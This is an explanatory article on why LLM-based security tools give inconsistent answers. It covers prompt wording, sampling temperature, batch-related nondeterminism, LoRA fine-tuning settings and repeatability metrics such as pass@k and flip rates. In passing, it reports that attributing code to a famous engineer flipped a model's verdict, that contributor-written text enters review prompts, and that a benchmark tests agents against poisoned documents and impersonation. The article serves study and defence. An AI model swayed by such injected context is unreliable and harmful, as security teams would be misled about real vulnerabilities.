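# How prompts, sampling and fine-tuning settings change the answers of LLM security tools

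## What LLM security tools do and which settings can change their answers

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text before it. An LLM security tool is a program that uses such a model for a security task, such as finding vulnerabilities in source code or sorting alerts. Security teams have long used rule-based software for many of these tasks. For example, static analysis (often called SAST, for static application security testing) checks source code against rules without running it, and normally gives the same findings for the same code and rules. An LLM's answers, however, can change when someone rewords the instruction, repeats the request, or trains the model again with different settings.

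In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT 5.2 a function that doesn't check whether certain names in its input are unique, so duplicate names crash the program. Given a neutral instruction to review the code, the model answered SAFE. When they added a sentence attributing the same code to a principal security engineer formerly of Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, the model answered VULNERABLE. The new verdict was right, but its explanation was wrong because it named a memory problem that the function does not have. The added sentence is more than a rewording because it gives information about the code's author, but that information has no bearing on whether the function is safe.

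Repeating the same prompt can have a similar effect. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the vulnerability researcher Sean Heelan (2025) reports sending OpenAI's o3 model the same prompt and Linux kernel code 100 times. The model found a flaw he already knew about in 8 runs and concluded in 66 that the code had no bug. Answers from newer models still vary. *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, from the security vendor Tenable, reports that its testers got different numbers of issues and different severity rankings when they gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview an unchanged prompt. Tenable has a commercial interest in contrasting the model with conventional scanners.

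### Kinds of tool

Code scanners read source code and report suspected vulnerabilities. The simplest answer is yes or no, but a tool may also have to name the type of flaw, often by its number in the public catalogue CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), and grade its severity (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, *LLMs in Software Security*, 2025). Commercial scanners now work on whole repositories. Anthropic's Claude Security runs a baseline scan, rescans later changes, and marks a finding as fixed once it is patched, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (2026). OpenAI says that its own product, Codex Security, also executes a suspected flaw in an isolated environment, where possible, to find out whether it is real. Some tools use a conventional scanner to find suspected flaws and the model only to check the scanner's alerts. *Case-Level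 Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) examines this arrangement.

An alert triage tool passes an alert, or a series of logged events, from a monitoring system to the model and asks how suspicious it is. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) covers the closely related task of reconstructing an attack from logs, in which each event gets a label of low, medium or high suspicion. A phishing filter asks the model only whether an email or a web page is phishing, and then delivers the message, holds it back or warns the user.

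Threat-intelligence extraction differs from these tasks because it produces a list rather than a verdict. The model reads a report about an attack and returns the malware names, server addresses and techniques in a format other software can load. Typical errors are omitting an address or inventing one.

Penetration-testing agents attack a system with its owner's permission. The model issues a command and uses the output to choose the next one, so a small difference early in a run can change the rest of the run. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trains such an agent for privilege escalation on Linux, which means gaining administrator rights from an ordinary account.

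Guard models classify the inputs or outputs of another model as safe or unsafe. Scanners, which test language models for weaknesses, contain a similar classifier. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a scanner sends hostile prompts to a target model, records the responses, and passes each prompt and its response to an evaluator that returns a binary label.

Code scanners have the most test material. Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Detection*, list more than twenty labelled datasets for them.

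### The path of a request

Suppose that a scanner has to judge one C function that copies text into a buffer. The tool first places the function in a prompt template, the fixed text around each item. A template that Tihanyi and colleagues used casts the model as a security analyst and asks for the vulnerable lines and their CWE numbers, or an empty list if there are none. Shahriar and colleagues write the complete prompt as

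P = C ‖ S ‖ Σ

where C is the instruction together with any background information, S is the code, Σ is the required output format, and ‖ joins one text to the next.

Settings affect all three parts. For S, someone has to decide how much surrounding code to include. In Heelan's test, o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs with about 3,300 lines of code, and in 1 of 100 with about 12,000 lines. C often holds more than the user typed. Shahriar and colleagues note that the review tool PR-Agent puts the title, branch name and description that a contributor wrote into the same message as the code. In Claude Security, a team can document how it deploys its code and edit the threat model, which describes what attackers could try and reach. Later scans use both to assess what to flag. These changes in context are supposed to change the findings, but problems arise when context that should make no difference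 also changes them.

The tool also sends a system prompt, the standing instructions that the deployer gives the model before any user input. Deployers do not always know what effect these instructions have. Heelan, who likened his system prompt to saying a prayer, urged o3 to report nothing rather than risk a false alarm, but he had not run enough tests to know whether this helped.

The next setting is the model. Providers may serve several snapshots, or exact versions, under one name. *PromptAudit* (Camarato, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2026) lists one of its five models as "mistral:latest", a label that can point to different files on different dates. Anyone repeating the experiment needs to know which file was used.

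For each position in its answer, the model calculates a probability for every possible token (a word or part of a word), and a sampling procedure picks one. The temperature controls how random this pick is. Camarato and colleagues set it to 0.2 and added two filters. Top-k of 40 keeps only the forty most probable tokens, and top-p of 0.9 keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. They also capped the answer at 250 tokens, so a model that explains its reasoning at length may run out of tokens before it gives a verdict.

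Camarato and colleagues could also ask for the verdict on the first line or the last. The model writes from beginning to end, so a verdict on the first line cannot be based on the explanation below it.

A parser then converts the text into a label. *PromptAudit* has three parser modes. The strict parser accepts only a single word, SAFE or VULNERABLE, in the agreed place. The structured parser also accepts set phrases such as "Final answer: SAFE". The full parser also searches the whole response for words such as "exploitable" or "secure", and returns UNKNOWN if the evidence conflicts. If the response were "The copy is secure as long as the caller checks the length", the strict parser would find no verdict and the full parser would probably record SAFE, although a human reviewer might well want to check the caller. Shahriar and colleagues instead require a structured answer in JSON format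 and resend the request if none arrives, which replaces a missing verdict with a new sample.

Parsing can matter as much in other tools. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting insider threats, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 produced 23 labels for suspicious behaviour under one prompt variant, none of which matched the benchmark's fixed vocabulary.

After the model's output is parsed, a triage team still has to decide which labels raise an alarm. A team that treats "medium" suspicion as an alert will get more alerts from the same output than a team that waits for "high".

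### Fine-tuning and its settings

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into probabilities. The settings described so far leave them unchanged. To fine-tune a model, a developer collects examples with known answers, such as functions marked vulnerable or safe, and a training program adjusts the weights to make the right answers more probable. Tihanyi and colleagues report that around 73% of recent studies adapt models to vulnerability detection this way. Prompting is quicker to try because it needs no training.

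Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps. In the basic method, each step changes a weight w to w − ηg, where g measures how the error changes with that weight and η is the learning rate. A very low learning rate leaves the model almost unchanged, while a very high one can destroy abilities it already had. The number of epochs is the number of passes through the training examples. With too few epochs the model learns little, and with too many it can memorise the examples instead of learning what they have in common.

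Class balance is the ratio of vulnerable to safe examples in the training data. It matters particularly in security because real vulnerabilities are rare. If 95 of every 100 training functions are safe, a model that always answers "safe" is right 95% of the time but finds no vulnerabilities. Developers can drop some of the safe examples or give the vulnerable ones more weight. Either change makes the model more likely to flag code as vulnerable.

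The random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples, and is unrelated to the task. If two seeds produce noticeably different detectors, the difference is due to chance, and an improvement of the same size from a new method may be too.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids this by leaving each original weight matrix W fixed and training two small matrices beside it. The fine-tuned model then uses

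W + (α/r)BA

in place of W. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so that the product BA has the same shape as W. The number r is the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, W holds about 16.8 million weights, whereas B and A at rank 8 together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. B usually starts at zero and A at random values, which the seed determines, so training begins from the unchanged model.

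The constant α (alpha) scales the change by a factor of α/r, where r is the rank. With α at 16, the factor is 2 at rank 8 and 1 at rank 16. An experiment that doubles the rank without changing α therefore changes both the capacity of the added matrices and how strongly their output is scaled.

### Measuring the answers

Suppose that a scanner judges 200 functions whose true status is known, with the following (invented) result.

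| | Reported vulnerable | Reported safe | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 vulnerable functions | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 100 safe functions | 20 | 70 | 10 |

Precision is the share of reported problems that are real, here 60 out of 80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of real problems that the tool reports, here 60 out of 100, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value, so a tool cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

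The last column counts abstentions, which are outputs without a readable verdict. Coverage, the share of items that get a verdict, is 180 out of 200, or 0.90. The recall of 0.60 counts the ten unanswered vulnerable functions as missed. Excluding them would raise recall to 0.67 and F1 to 0.71, even though the tool's outputs would be the same. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) distinguishes a "valid-only" F1 from a "conservative" one. Camarato and colleagues count abstentions on vulnerable code as misses and also multiply F1 by coverage, which gives an "effective F1" of 0.60 in this example.

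Whether an abstention does harm depends on what the team does with it. The review prompt in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) explicitly allows the verdict "uncertain". A team can pass these cases to a person, whereas a vulnerable function labeled "safe" gets no further review.

A change in settings can raise F1 without clearly making a tool better at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones. For example, a new instruction might lead the same model to flag 80 of the vulnerable functions and 40 of the safe ones. F1 would rise to 0.73, but false alarms would double. The tool would have moved to another operating point, which is a different balance between missed problems and false alarms. Precision also depends on how common real problems are, and many research datasets are half vulnerable, unlike production code. If the scanner in the table were run on 1,900 safe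 functions instead of 100 and still flagged a fifth of them, it would raise 380 false alarms alongside its 60 correct ones, and precision would fall from 0.75 to 0.14.

Totals can also hide variation between runs. A second run might produce exactly the same table with a different set of 60 functions in the first cell. The tool would look stable to someone comparing F1 scores, even if it flagged a developer's function on Monday and cleared it on Tuesday.

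### Same request, equivalent request, changed model

"Is the tool consistent?" is really three questions, and a tool can do well on one of them and badly on another.

Repeatability is whether the same request gives the same answer, and only repeated runs can measure it. It is distinct from accuracy, because a static analysis rule that misses a flaw will miss it every time. The security company Snyk compared models with its own static analyser, running each task five times. The analyser scored 100%, but Snyk had used it to define the reference findings and points out that the score means only that the analyser reproduced its own results.

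A tool has prompt robustness if it gives the same answer to equivalent requests. The opposite is what Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, call prompt sensitivity, or how strongly the output depends on the exact wording. A tool can answer consistently when the same prompt is repeated and still lack prompt robustness. Shahriar and colleagues ran everything three times on a subset of their data and found a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points between runs, while switching from reassuring to alarming context shifted recall by an average of almost 20 points.

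It is hard to decide which requests are equivalent. Asking a model to verify that code follows secure coding guidelines is close to asking it to identify violations, but Shahriar and colleagues concede that these are different tasks. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* compares a detailed system prompt with a minimal one that leaves out the procedural guidance. If an agent does worse with the minimal prompt, the cause may be sensitivity to wording or the missing guidance.

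A security tool may answer an identical request differently after its model's weights change, because a developer has fine-tuned it again with another seed or a provider has replaced the snapshot. Good results on repeatability and wording may not hold for the new model, since they came from testing the old one. A team that fine-tunes its own detector can at least train it several times and compare the results before choosing a version. Customers of a hosted model usually get whichever version the provider serves, and may notice an update only when the findings change.

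## Why answers vary and how the variation is measured

### Temperature and the choice of a token

Before a language model picks a token, it calculates a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, put the size of a typical vocabulary at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If token i has the logit y_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

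p_i = exp(y_i / T) / Σ_j exp(y_j / T)

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary.

As an example, a code scanner must answer VULNERABLE or SAFE, each word is a single token, and all other tokens have negligible probability. For one function, the logits are 2.0 for VULNERABLE and 1.5 for SAFE. At temperature 1, exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(1.5) is 4.48, so the probability of VULNERABLE is 7.39 / (7.39 + 4.48), or 0.62. At temperature 0.2, dividing the logits by the temperature gives 10 and 7.5, and the probability rises to 0.92. The formula is undefined at temperature 0, so at that setting software takes the token with the highest logit (greedy decoding), and the scanner answers VULNERABLE every time.

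If rewording the instruction lowers the logit for VULNERABLE by 0.6, to 1.4, the scanner now answers SAFE every time at temperature 0. It is repeatable with either wording but not robust to the change. In this example, a low temperature even magnifies the effect. The rewording lowers the probability of VULNERABLE from 0.62 to 0.48 at temperature 1, from 0.92 to 0.38 at temperature 0.2, and from 1 to 0 at temperature 0. If the logit had started at 5.0, the same drop would have left the verdict unchanged at temperature 0. The effect therefore depends on the gap between the two logits, which someone who sees only the scanner's verdict cannot know.

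Fixing the sampler's random seed has a similar limitation. The sampler uses a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal compare this to a Monte Carlo simulation, which is random by design but reproducible once the seed and the computing environment are fixed. At temperature 1, the scanner might answer SAFE for the function above with one seed, and it would then clear the function on every run. With another seed, it would probably have flagged it. The team would have no sign that the decision was close.

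Some recent models do not let users set the temperature. A team that uses one can measure the variation only at the setting the provider has chosen.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical outputs

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with temperature 0 and a fixed seed. A model's highest and lowest accuracy on the same set differed by up to 15%. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, are now old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones. A more lasting result is that Llama-3-8B gave identical outputs in a small control experiment, where they ran it on their own graphics processors (GPUs) without the usual speed optimisations. This suggests that the software that serves the models is one source of the variation.

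Part of the variation comes from rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's logits are computed from many sums, so a different order of addition can change their last digits.

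Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, disputes a common explanation for why the order changes between two identical requests, which is that a GPU's many cores work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. It repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. The calculation that produces a model's logits normally contains no step whose result depends on which core finishes first.

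The company traces the variation to batching instead. A server processes requests from several users together, and the number in each batch depends on how busy the server is. The GPU programs that do the calculations, called kernels, divide up sums differently depending on the size of the batch. In a large batch, each core can do all the additions for one request. In a small batch this would leave cores idle, so the kernel may split one sum between several cores and add the partial results, which changes the order of the additions. The number of other users' requests can therefore affect the last digits of the logits, although their text does not enter the calculation. As a result, a scanner may get different answers if it submits the same function at a quiet hour and at a busy one.

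A rounding error can change which token the model picks only when two tokens are almost tied, so it is far too small to close the gap of 0.5 in the example above. A long explanation has hundreds of tokens where this could happen, compared with one in a one-word verdict, and after the first different token the model continues from a different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, and that changing the number or version of the GPUs can change the responses under greedy decoding. A scanner is therefore worth retesting after a move to new hardware, even if the model and the prompt stay the same.

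### Batch-invariant inference and its costs

Thinking Machines Lab proposes making the kernels batch-invariant, so that they add the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size. This requires new kernels for matrix multiplication, attention, and a normalisation step called RMSNorm. Lu (2025), in *Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that when the company tested the ordinary kernels, 1,000 greedy samples from the model Qwen3-235B produced 80 distinct outputs, the most frequent of which appeared 78 times. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that 1,000 repeated runs with batch-invariant kernels gave identical outputs. It also reports an overhead of about 61.5% in the first implementation and about 34% after the developers of SGLang, a widely used serving program, built the kernels into it.

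The serving program vLLM offers a similar mode, which an operator turns on with one setting. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation still labels it a beta feature, lists the models on which the developers have verified it, and warns that it may slow the server. Its example uses a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed, so reproducible output does not require temperature 0.

Prefix caching, like batch size, can change the arithmetic behind an answer. Many servers keep the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, which changes how many tokens the model processes in one pass. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by sending every request alone, so that no other user can influence the batch. The effect is relevant to security scanners because they place the same template in front of every function, giving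 the server a shared beginning to reuse. SGLang's deterministic mode works with its cache in two of three attention implementations, but its developers measured the mode's speed with the cache switched off. The overhead of about 34% therefore does not show how much determinism slows a server that relies on caching.

*Vosti* (2026) concludes more broadly that determinism must hold across the whole serving system. A server may also split long prompts into chunks or compute several candidate tokens at once, and either can change the shape of the calculation. Invariant kernels do not help if the surrounding software changes their input.

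Other designs try to reduce the slowdown from deterministic inference. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the faster ordinary kernels but controls the shape of the work they receive, and reports 15 to 324% higher throughput than batch-invariant inference. It works best when many requests arrive together and all of them need deterministic output. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* describes LLM-42, which generates tokens at normal speed, checks them, and rolls back those that fail. Its overhead grows roughly with the share of traffic that needs determinism.

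A team that runs its own model can choose among these options. A customer of a hosted model depends on the provider, and Hydari and Iqbal note that setting a seed usually cannot remove the variation that serving introduces in managed services. Even if a model were fully deterministic, its answers could still change with the wording of the prompt.

### Agents and long chains of decisions

An agent's early steps affect its later ones, and those steps can vary for reasons other than sampling. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed does not keep a web page unchanged or prevent a timeout, so replaying a run exactly also requires recordings of what the tools returned.

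In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) report a case from a penetration-testing platform they built. Two customers independently noticed that rescanning unchanged code with the same model version gave a different number of findings. To explain this, the researchers derive an upper bound on the chance that two runs follow the same path.

The bound follows from a single decision. Suppose that the agent picks option j with probability q_j. Two independent runs in the same state both pick option j with probability q_j², so they make the same choice with probability Σ_j q_j². Let κ (kappa) be the largest value that this sum takes at any decision in the run. As long as the two runs have agreed so far, they are in the same state, and they agree on the next decision with probability at most κ. Multiplying over L decisions gives

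P(two runs agree on all L decisions) ≤ κ^L

An agent that chooses between two options and picks one of them 97.4% of the time has a κ of about 0.95. The probability that two runs agree on all of 50 such decisions is at most 0.08. This upper bound rises to 0.22 if κ is 0.97, and to 0.60 if κ is 0.95 but there are only 10 decisions.

The bound assumes that the two runs draw their random numbers independently, which a shared seed would violate, and that the environment reacts in the same way to the same action. If the environment's reactions vary, agreement will usually be even lower. L should count only decisions with more than one possible outcome, because including a single certain one would raise κ to 1 and make the bound useless. The decisions need not be independent of one another, because κ limits the chance of agreement at each step regardless of earlier decisions. Noumi and colleagues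 did not measure κ or L on their platform, so percentages like these illustrate the mechanism but do not predict how often a real agent repeats itself.

Two of the paper's conclusions do not follow from its formula. The first is that the number of decisions matters exponentially more than how certain each one is. Raising κ from 0.95 to 0.99 over 50 decisions lifts the limit to 0.61, about as much as keeping κ at 0.95 and cutting the number of decisions to 10. The second is that a lower temperature reduces κ. Under the paper's own definition, a lower temperature raises κ. For the scanner with logits of 2.0 and 1.5, κ is 0.53 at temperature 1 and 0.86 at temperature 0.2. The advice to take decisions away from the model can still be sound, since a developer can replace a choice with a fixed rule but cannot easily make every remaining choice 99% certain.

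Two runs can also take different paths and report the same vulnerabilities. Noumi and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the reports directly, by dividing the number of findings that appear in both by the number that appear in either. If two scans report ten findings each and share six, there are 14 different findings and the agreement is 6/14, or 0.43.

### Measuring repeatability

For tools that return one answer per item, Atil and colleagues define two agreement rates over N runs. TARr@N is the share of items for which the raw text is identical in all N runs, and TARa@N is the share for which the parsed answer is identical. On 100 college mathematics questions, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 50% of the questions, but it did not produce identical text in all ten runs for any question. A security analyst who reads only the verdict would care about the parsed answer.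 Variation in the text matters more when software parses the output, because the parser may fail on an unexpected format.

Average accuracy is a poor substitute for such rates. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and counted a question as answered consistently if at least nine of the ten answers were the same. At temperature 0.3, Llama-3-8B had an average accuracy of 59%, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.4 percentage points, but it answered only 53% of the questions consistently.

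Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model, answered 98% of the questions consistently at temperature 0.7, but it was consistently wrong on 29% of all questions. Repeating a scan would not expose such errors.

The same model looks far less repeatable in the tests by Atil and colleagues. On four subjects from MMLU, the benchmark Pinhanez and colleagues also took their questions from, Mixtral-8x7B gave ten identical answers for between 7% and 63% of the questions, even at temperature 0. Requiring all ten answers to match is a stricter criterion, which explains some of the gap but probably not most of it. Pinhanez and colleagues limited most responses to three tokens and ran this model on their own hardware, whereas Atil and colleagues used hosted services and found that agreement fell as responses grew longer. A repeatability score therefore applies only to a complete set-up, including the output format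 and the server, and readers cannot infer it from the model's name and temperature alone.

### Measuring the effect of wording

The simplest measure of prompt robustness is the spread, the difference between the best and worst score across a set of equivalent prompts. If three wordings give a scanner F1 scores of 0.70, 0.64 and 0.52, the spread is 0.18. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured the spread across prompts that differed only in formatting, such as separators and spacing. They found spreads of up to 76 percentage points in accuracy for LLaMA-2-13B.

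The spread between the best and worst prompts' scores is easy to interpret because it shows how much a user could lose by choosing an unlucky prompt. But it depends on how many prompts the experimenter tries, since adding a prompt can widen the spread but never narrow it. The spread can also be zero when two prompts catch different vulnerabilities but the same number of them.

The decision-flip rate is the share of items whose verdict differs between two prompts. It includes changes that cancel out in the total number of alarms. If a rewording turns 15 of 200 verdicts from vulnerable to safe and another 15 from safe to vulnerable, the number of alarms stays the same but the flip rate is 15%.

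Some of these flips would have occurred without any rewording, so the flip rate needs a baseline from repeated runs of the same prompt. The scanner from the beginning of this section, whose logit for VULNERABLE fell from 2.0 to 1.4, shows how large this baseline can be.

| Temperature | Chance that two runs with the original wording disagree | Chance that a run with the original wording and one with the new wording disagree |
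|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

At temperature 1, an experimenter who ran each wording once would see the answer flip about half the time. They might blame the wording, but almost all of the disagreement comes from sampling. At temperature 0.2, the wording has a clear effect. One run per prompt is not enough to separate the effects of wording and sampling unless the output is deterministic.

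A flip rate also misses changes that stop just short of altering the verdict. POSIX, a prompt sensitivity index by Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), uses the model's probabilities instead. Take N equivalent prompts x_1 to x_N, and let y_j be the response to prompt x_j, with a length of L_j tokens. The index is

POSIX = 1 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ_i Σ_j (1 / L_j) × |log P(y_j | x_i) − log P(y_j | x_j)|

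For each response, the formula compares the probability the model assigns to it after the prompt that produced it with the probability after each of the other wordings. It divides by the response's length so that long responses don't dominate the index. The index is zero if rewording the prompt never changes the probability of a response.

In the scanner example at temperature 1, the more probable verdict serves as the response to each wording. The original wording gives VULNERABLE, whose log probability changes by 0.27 under the new wording. The new wording gives SAFE, whose log probability changes by 0.33 under the original. The index is the average of these changes, 0.30. If the rewording had lowered the logit by 0.4 instead of 0.6, VULNERABLE would have remained the more probable verdict, so the flip rate at temperature 0 would have been zero. The index would still have been 0.17, which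 suggests that a slightly larger change could alter the verdict.

POSIX requires access to token probabilities, which customers of a security product rarely have. It also covers the whole response, so a model that words its explanation differently can get a high score even if its verdicts never change. The flip rate is a more direct measure for someone who acts on verdicts, while POSIX is more useful to a developer who wants to find fragile prompts before they cause flips.

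### One success in k runs, or k successes

When a tool's answers vary between runs, its usefulness depends on how people use those answers. A researcher hunting for vulnerabilities may run a scanner ten times and check everything it reports, so the scanner only needs to find a flaw once. A team that uses the scanner to approve each code change needs it to find the flaw every time.

Two measures correspond to these uses. If a single run finds a given bug with probability p, and the runs are independent, then

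pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

is the chance that at least one of k runs finds it, and

pass^k = p^k

is the chance that all k runs do. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out how to estimate both from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs succeeded, the unbiased estimates are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

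where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The second formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If a scanner found a bug in three of five runs, there are ten possible pairs of runs and three of them contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.30.

Inserting the observed success rate into p^k instead would give 0.6², or 0.36. Milletarì and Kundu show that this overstates pass^k on average, because a chance rise in the observed rate increases its kth power more than an equal fall decreases it. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) uses this simpler method with five runs per task, so its estimates of repeated success are probably biased upwards.

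In Heelan's test, o3 found the known kernel flaw in 8 of 100 runs. For these results, the formulas give a pass@10 of 0.58, the chance that at least one of ten runs finds the flaw, and a pass^2 of 0.006, the chance that two runs both find it. Ten runs would therefore probably have been enough for a researcher who could also tell the real finding from the false reports.

Small numbers of runs leave a lot of uncertainty. If a scanner misses a bug in all five runs, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every k up to five, and so is its standard error under the usual formula. But five misses are weak evidence that the scanner cannot find the bug, because a scanner with a 45% chance of finding it on each run would still miss it five times in a row about 5% of the time.

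An attacker may need to succeed only once. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents follow security rules when they face poisoned documents, impersonation and similar attacks. It runs each task five times and counts a run as a success only if the agent breaks none of the rules. Here, pass^k is the chance that the agent withstands all k attempts, and 1 − pass^k is the chance that at least one gets through.

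### Why an average misleads

Both measures apply to one bug or task at a time, and the average success rate alone is not enough to calculate them for a whole set. For example, a uniform scanner might find each bug with probability 0.5, while a split scanner finds each bug in one half of the set with probability 0.9 and each bug in the other half with probability 0.1. Both find half of the bugs on average, so a test that reports only average recall would rank them equally.

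| | Average recall in one run | Found at least once in five runs | Found in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform scanner | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Split scanner | 50% | 70% | 30% |

The uniform scanner has a 0.5^5, or about 3%, chance of missing a given bug in all five runs. The split scanner finds practically all of the easy bugs within five runs but only 41% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. Repeated scanning helps the uniform scanner much more, but its reports also vary much more from run to run. A team can tell the two apart only by running the scanner several times and recording the results for each bug.

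In *DUMA-Bench*, agents passed 58.9% of the runs when a simulated user took part in the tasks. Raising 0.589 to the fifth power gives the chance that an agent withstands five attempts, about 7%, only if every task is equally hard for every agent. If difficulty varies, the average chance of five successes is higher, because agents can pass easy tasks repeatedly. Milletarì and Kundu therefore recommend calculating pass^k for each task before averaging.

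### Variation between tasks and within them

The difference between the two scanners also shows up in a variance calculation. Suppose that a test has M bugs and N runs per bug. Let τ² be the variance of the true detection probabilities between bugs, and let w be the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single run on a given bug. Milletarì and Kundu show that the average recall then has the variance

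Var = (τ² + w/N) / M

For a single run on a randomly chosen bug, the total variance, τ² + w, is 0.25 with either scanner. In the uniform scanner, τ² is 0 and w is 0.25, so all of the variance is run-to-run noise. In the split scanner, τ² is 0.16 and w is 0.09, so 64% of the variance reflects lasting differences between bugs and 36% is run-to-run noise. Sediqin and colleagues use τ² / (τ² + w) as the share of the variance that is signal.

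With 20 bugs and five runs each, the formula gives a standard error of the average recall of 5.0 percentage points for the uniform scanner and 9.4 for the split one. With unlimited runs, the error would fall to zero for the uniform scanner but only to 8.9 points for the split one, because 20 bugs are a small sample of all the bugs the scanner might encounter. Testing more bugs would reduce the error for both scanners.

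Treating every run as a new bug understates this uncertainty. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but pooling all 400 results as if they were independent gave 2.5. This mistake can make a chance difference between two tools look real.

A company choosing a scanner for code not yet written needs to consider both parts of the variance. If it only wants to know how reliably the scanner finds a fixed set of known bugs, it can leave out τ² and make the estimate as precise as it likes by adding runs. More runs cannot correct for test bugs that don't resemble those in the company's own code.

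Sediqin and colleagues ran five agent configurations five times each on 108 professional tasks from outside security, and sorted each result into pass, partial or fail. Depending on the configuration, between 18% and 46% of the tasks had results in more than one category across repeated runs. The study excluded runs that failed for technical reasons, such as a crashed environment, but daily users would see those failures too.

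## Experiments that change the prompt in vulnerability detection

*PromptAudit* (Camarato and colleagues, May 2026) measures how the prompt template affects a vulnerability scanner by changing the template while keeping the code samples, sampling settings and parser fixed. It tests five templates on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models (CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, Falcon, Gemma and Mistral) have about 7 billion parameters each and first came out in 2023 or early 2024, so they are far weaker than today's best models.

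### The five templates in PromptAudit

The code comes from CVEfixes, a public collection that links entries in the CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities to the code changes that fixed them. Camarato and colleagues drew 1,000 entries at random, which gave them 6,074 samples in 16 programming languages. The version of a file before the fix counts as vulnerable and the version after it as safe, so about half of the samples are vulnerable.

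The zero-shot template asks for a verdict without giving examples. The few-shot template adds labelled examples, such as a message-parsing function with and without a length check. The chain-of-thought template tells the model to go through inputs, validation, memory safety and other risks step by step. The adaptive template asks for this step-by-step analysis only if the code has risky features such as pointer arithmetic, and for a brief explanation if the code is obviously safe or vulnerable. Self-consistency submits the adaptive template five times and takes the majority verdict.

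The table shows the lowest and highest precision of each model across the templates, followed by its recall with each template.

| Model | Precision (range) | Recall: zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought | Adaptive | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.491–0.495 | 0.865 | 0.704 | 0.685 | 0.279 | 0.476 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.487–0.531 | 0.224 | 0.497 | 0.227 | 0.226 | 0.297 |
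| Falcon | 0.492–0.517 | 0.480 | 0.540 | 0.541 | 0.223 | 0.216 |
| Gemma | 0.488–0.646 | 0.060 | 0.063 | 0.420 | 0.057 | 0.486 |
| Mistral | 0.499–0.517 | 0.438 | 0.359 | 0.423 | 0.280 | 0.375 |

CodeLlama shows the largest change. Out of 1,000 vulnerable samples, it would miss 135 with the zero-shot template and 721 with the adaptive one, counting samples without a verdict as missed. Its precision was 0.492 with both templates, and its accuracy rose only from 0.472 to 0.484. A team that tracked only precision or accuracy would not notice that it missed more than five times as many vulnerabilities with the adaptive template.

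No template was best for every model. CodeLlama found more vulnerable samples with the plain zero-shot request than with any other template. Gemma found almost none with that request, but found 42% of them with the chain-of-thought template. The same change made no difference to DeepSeek-Coder.

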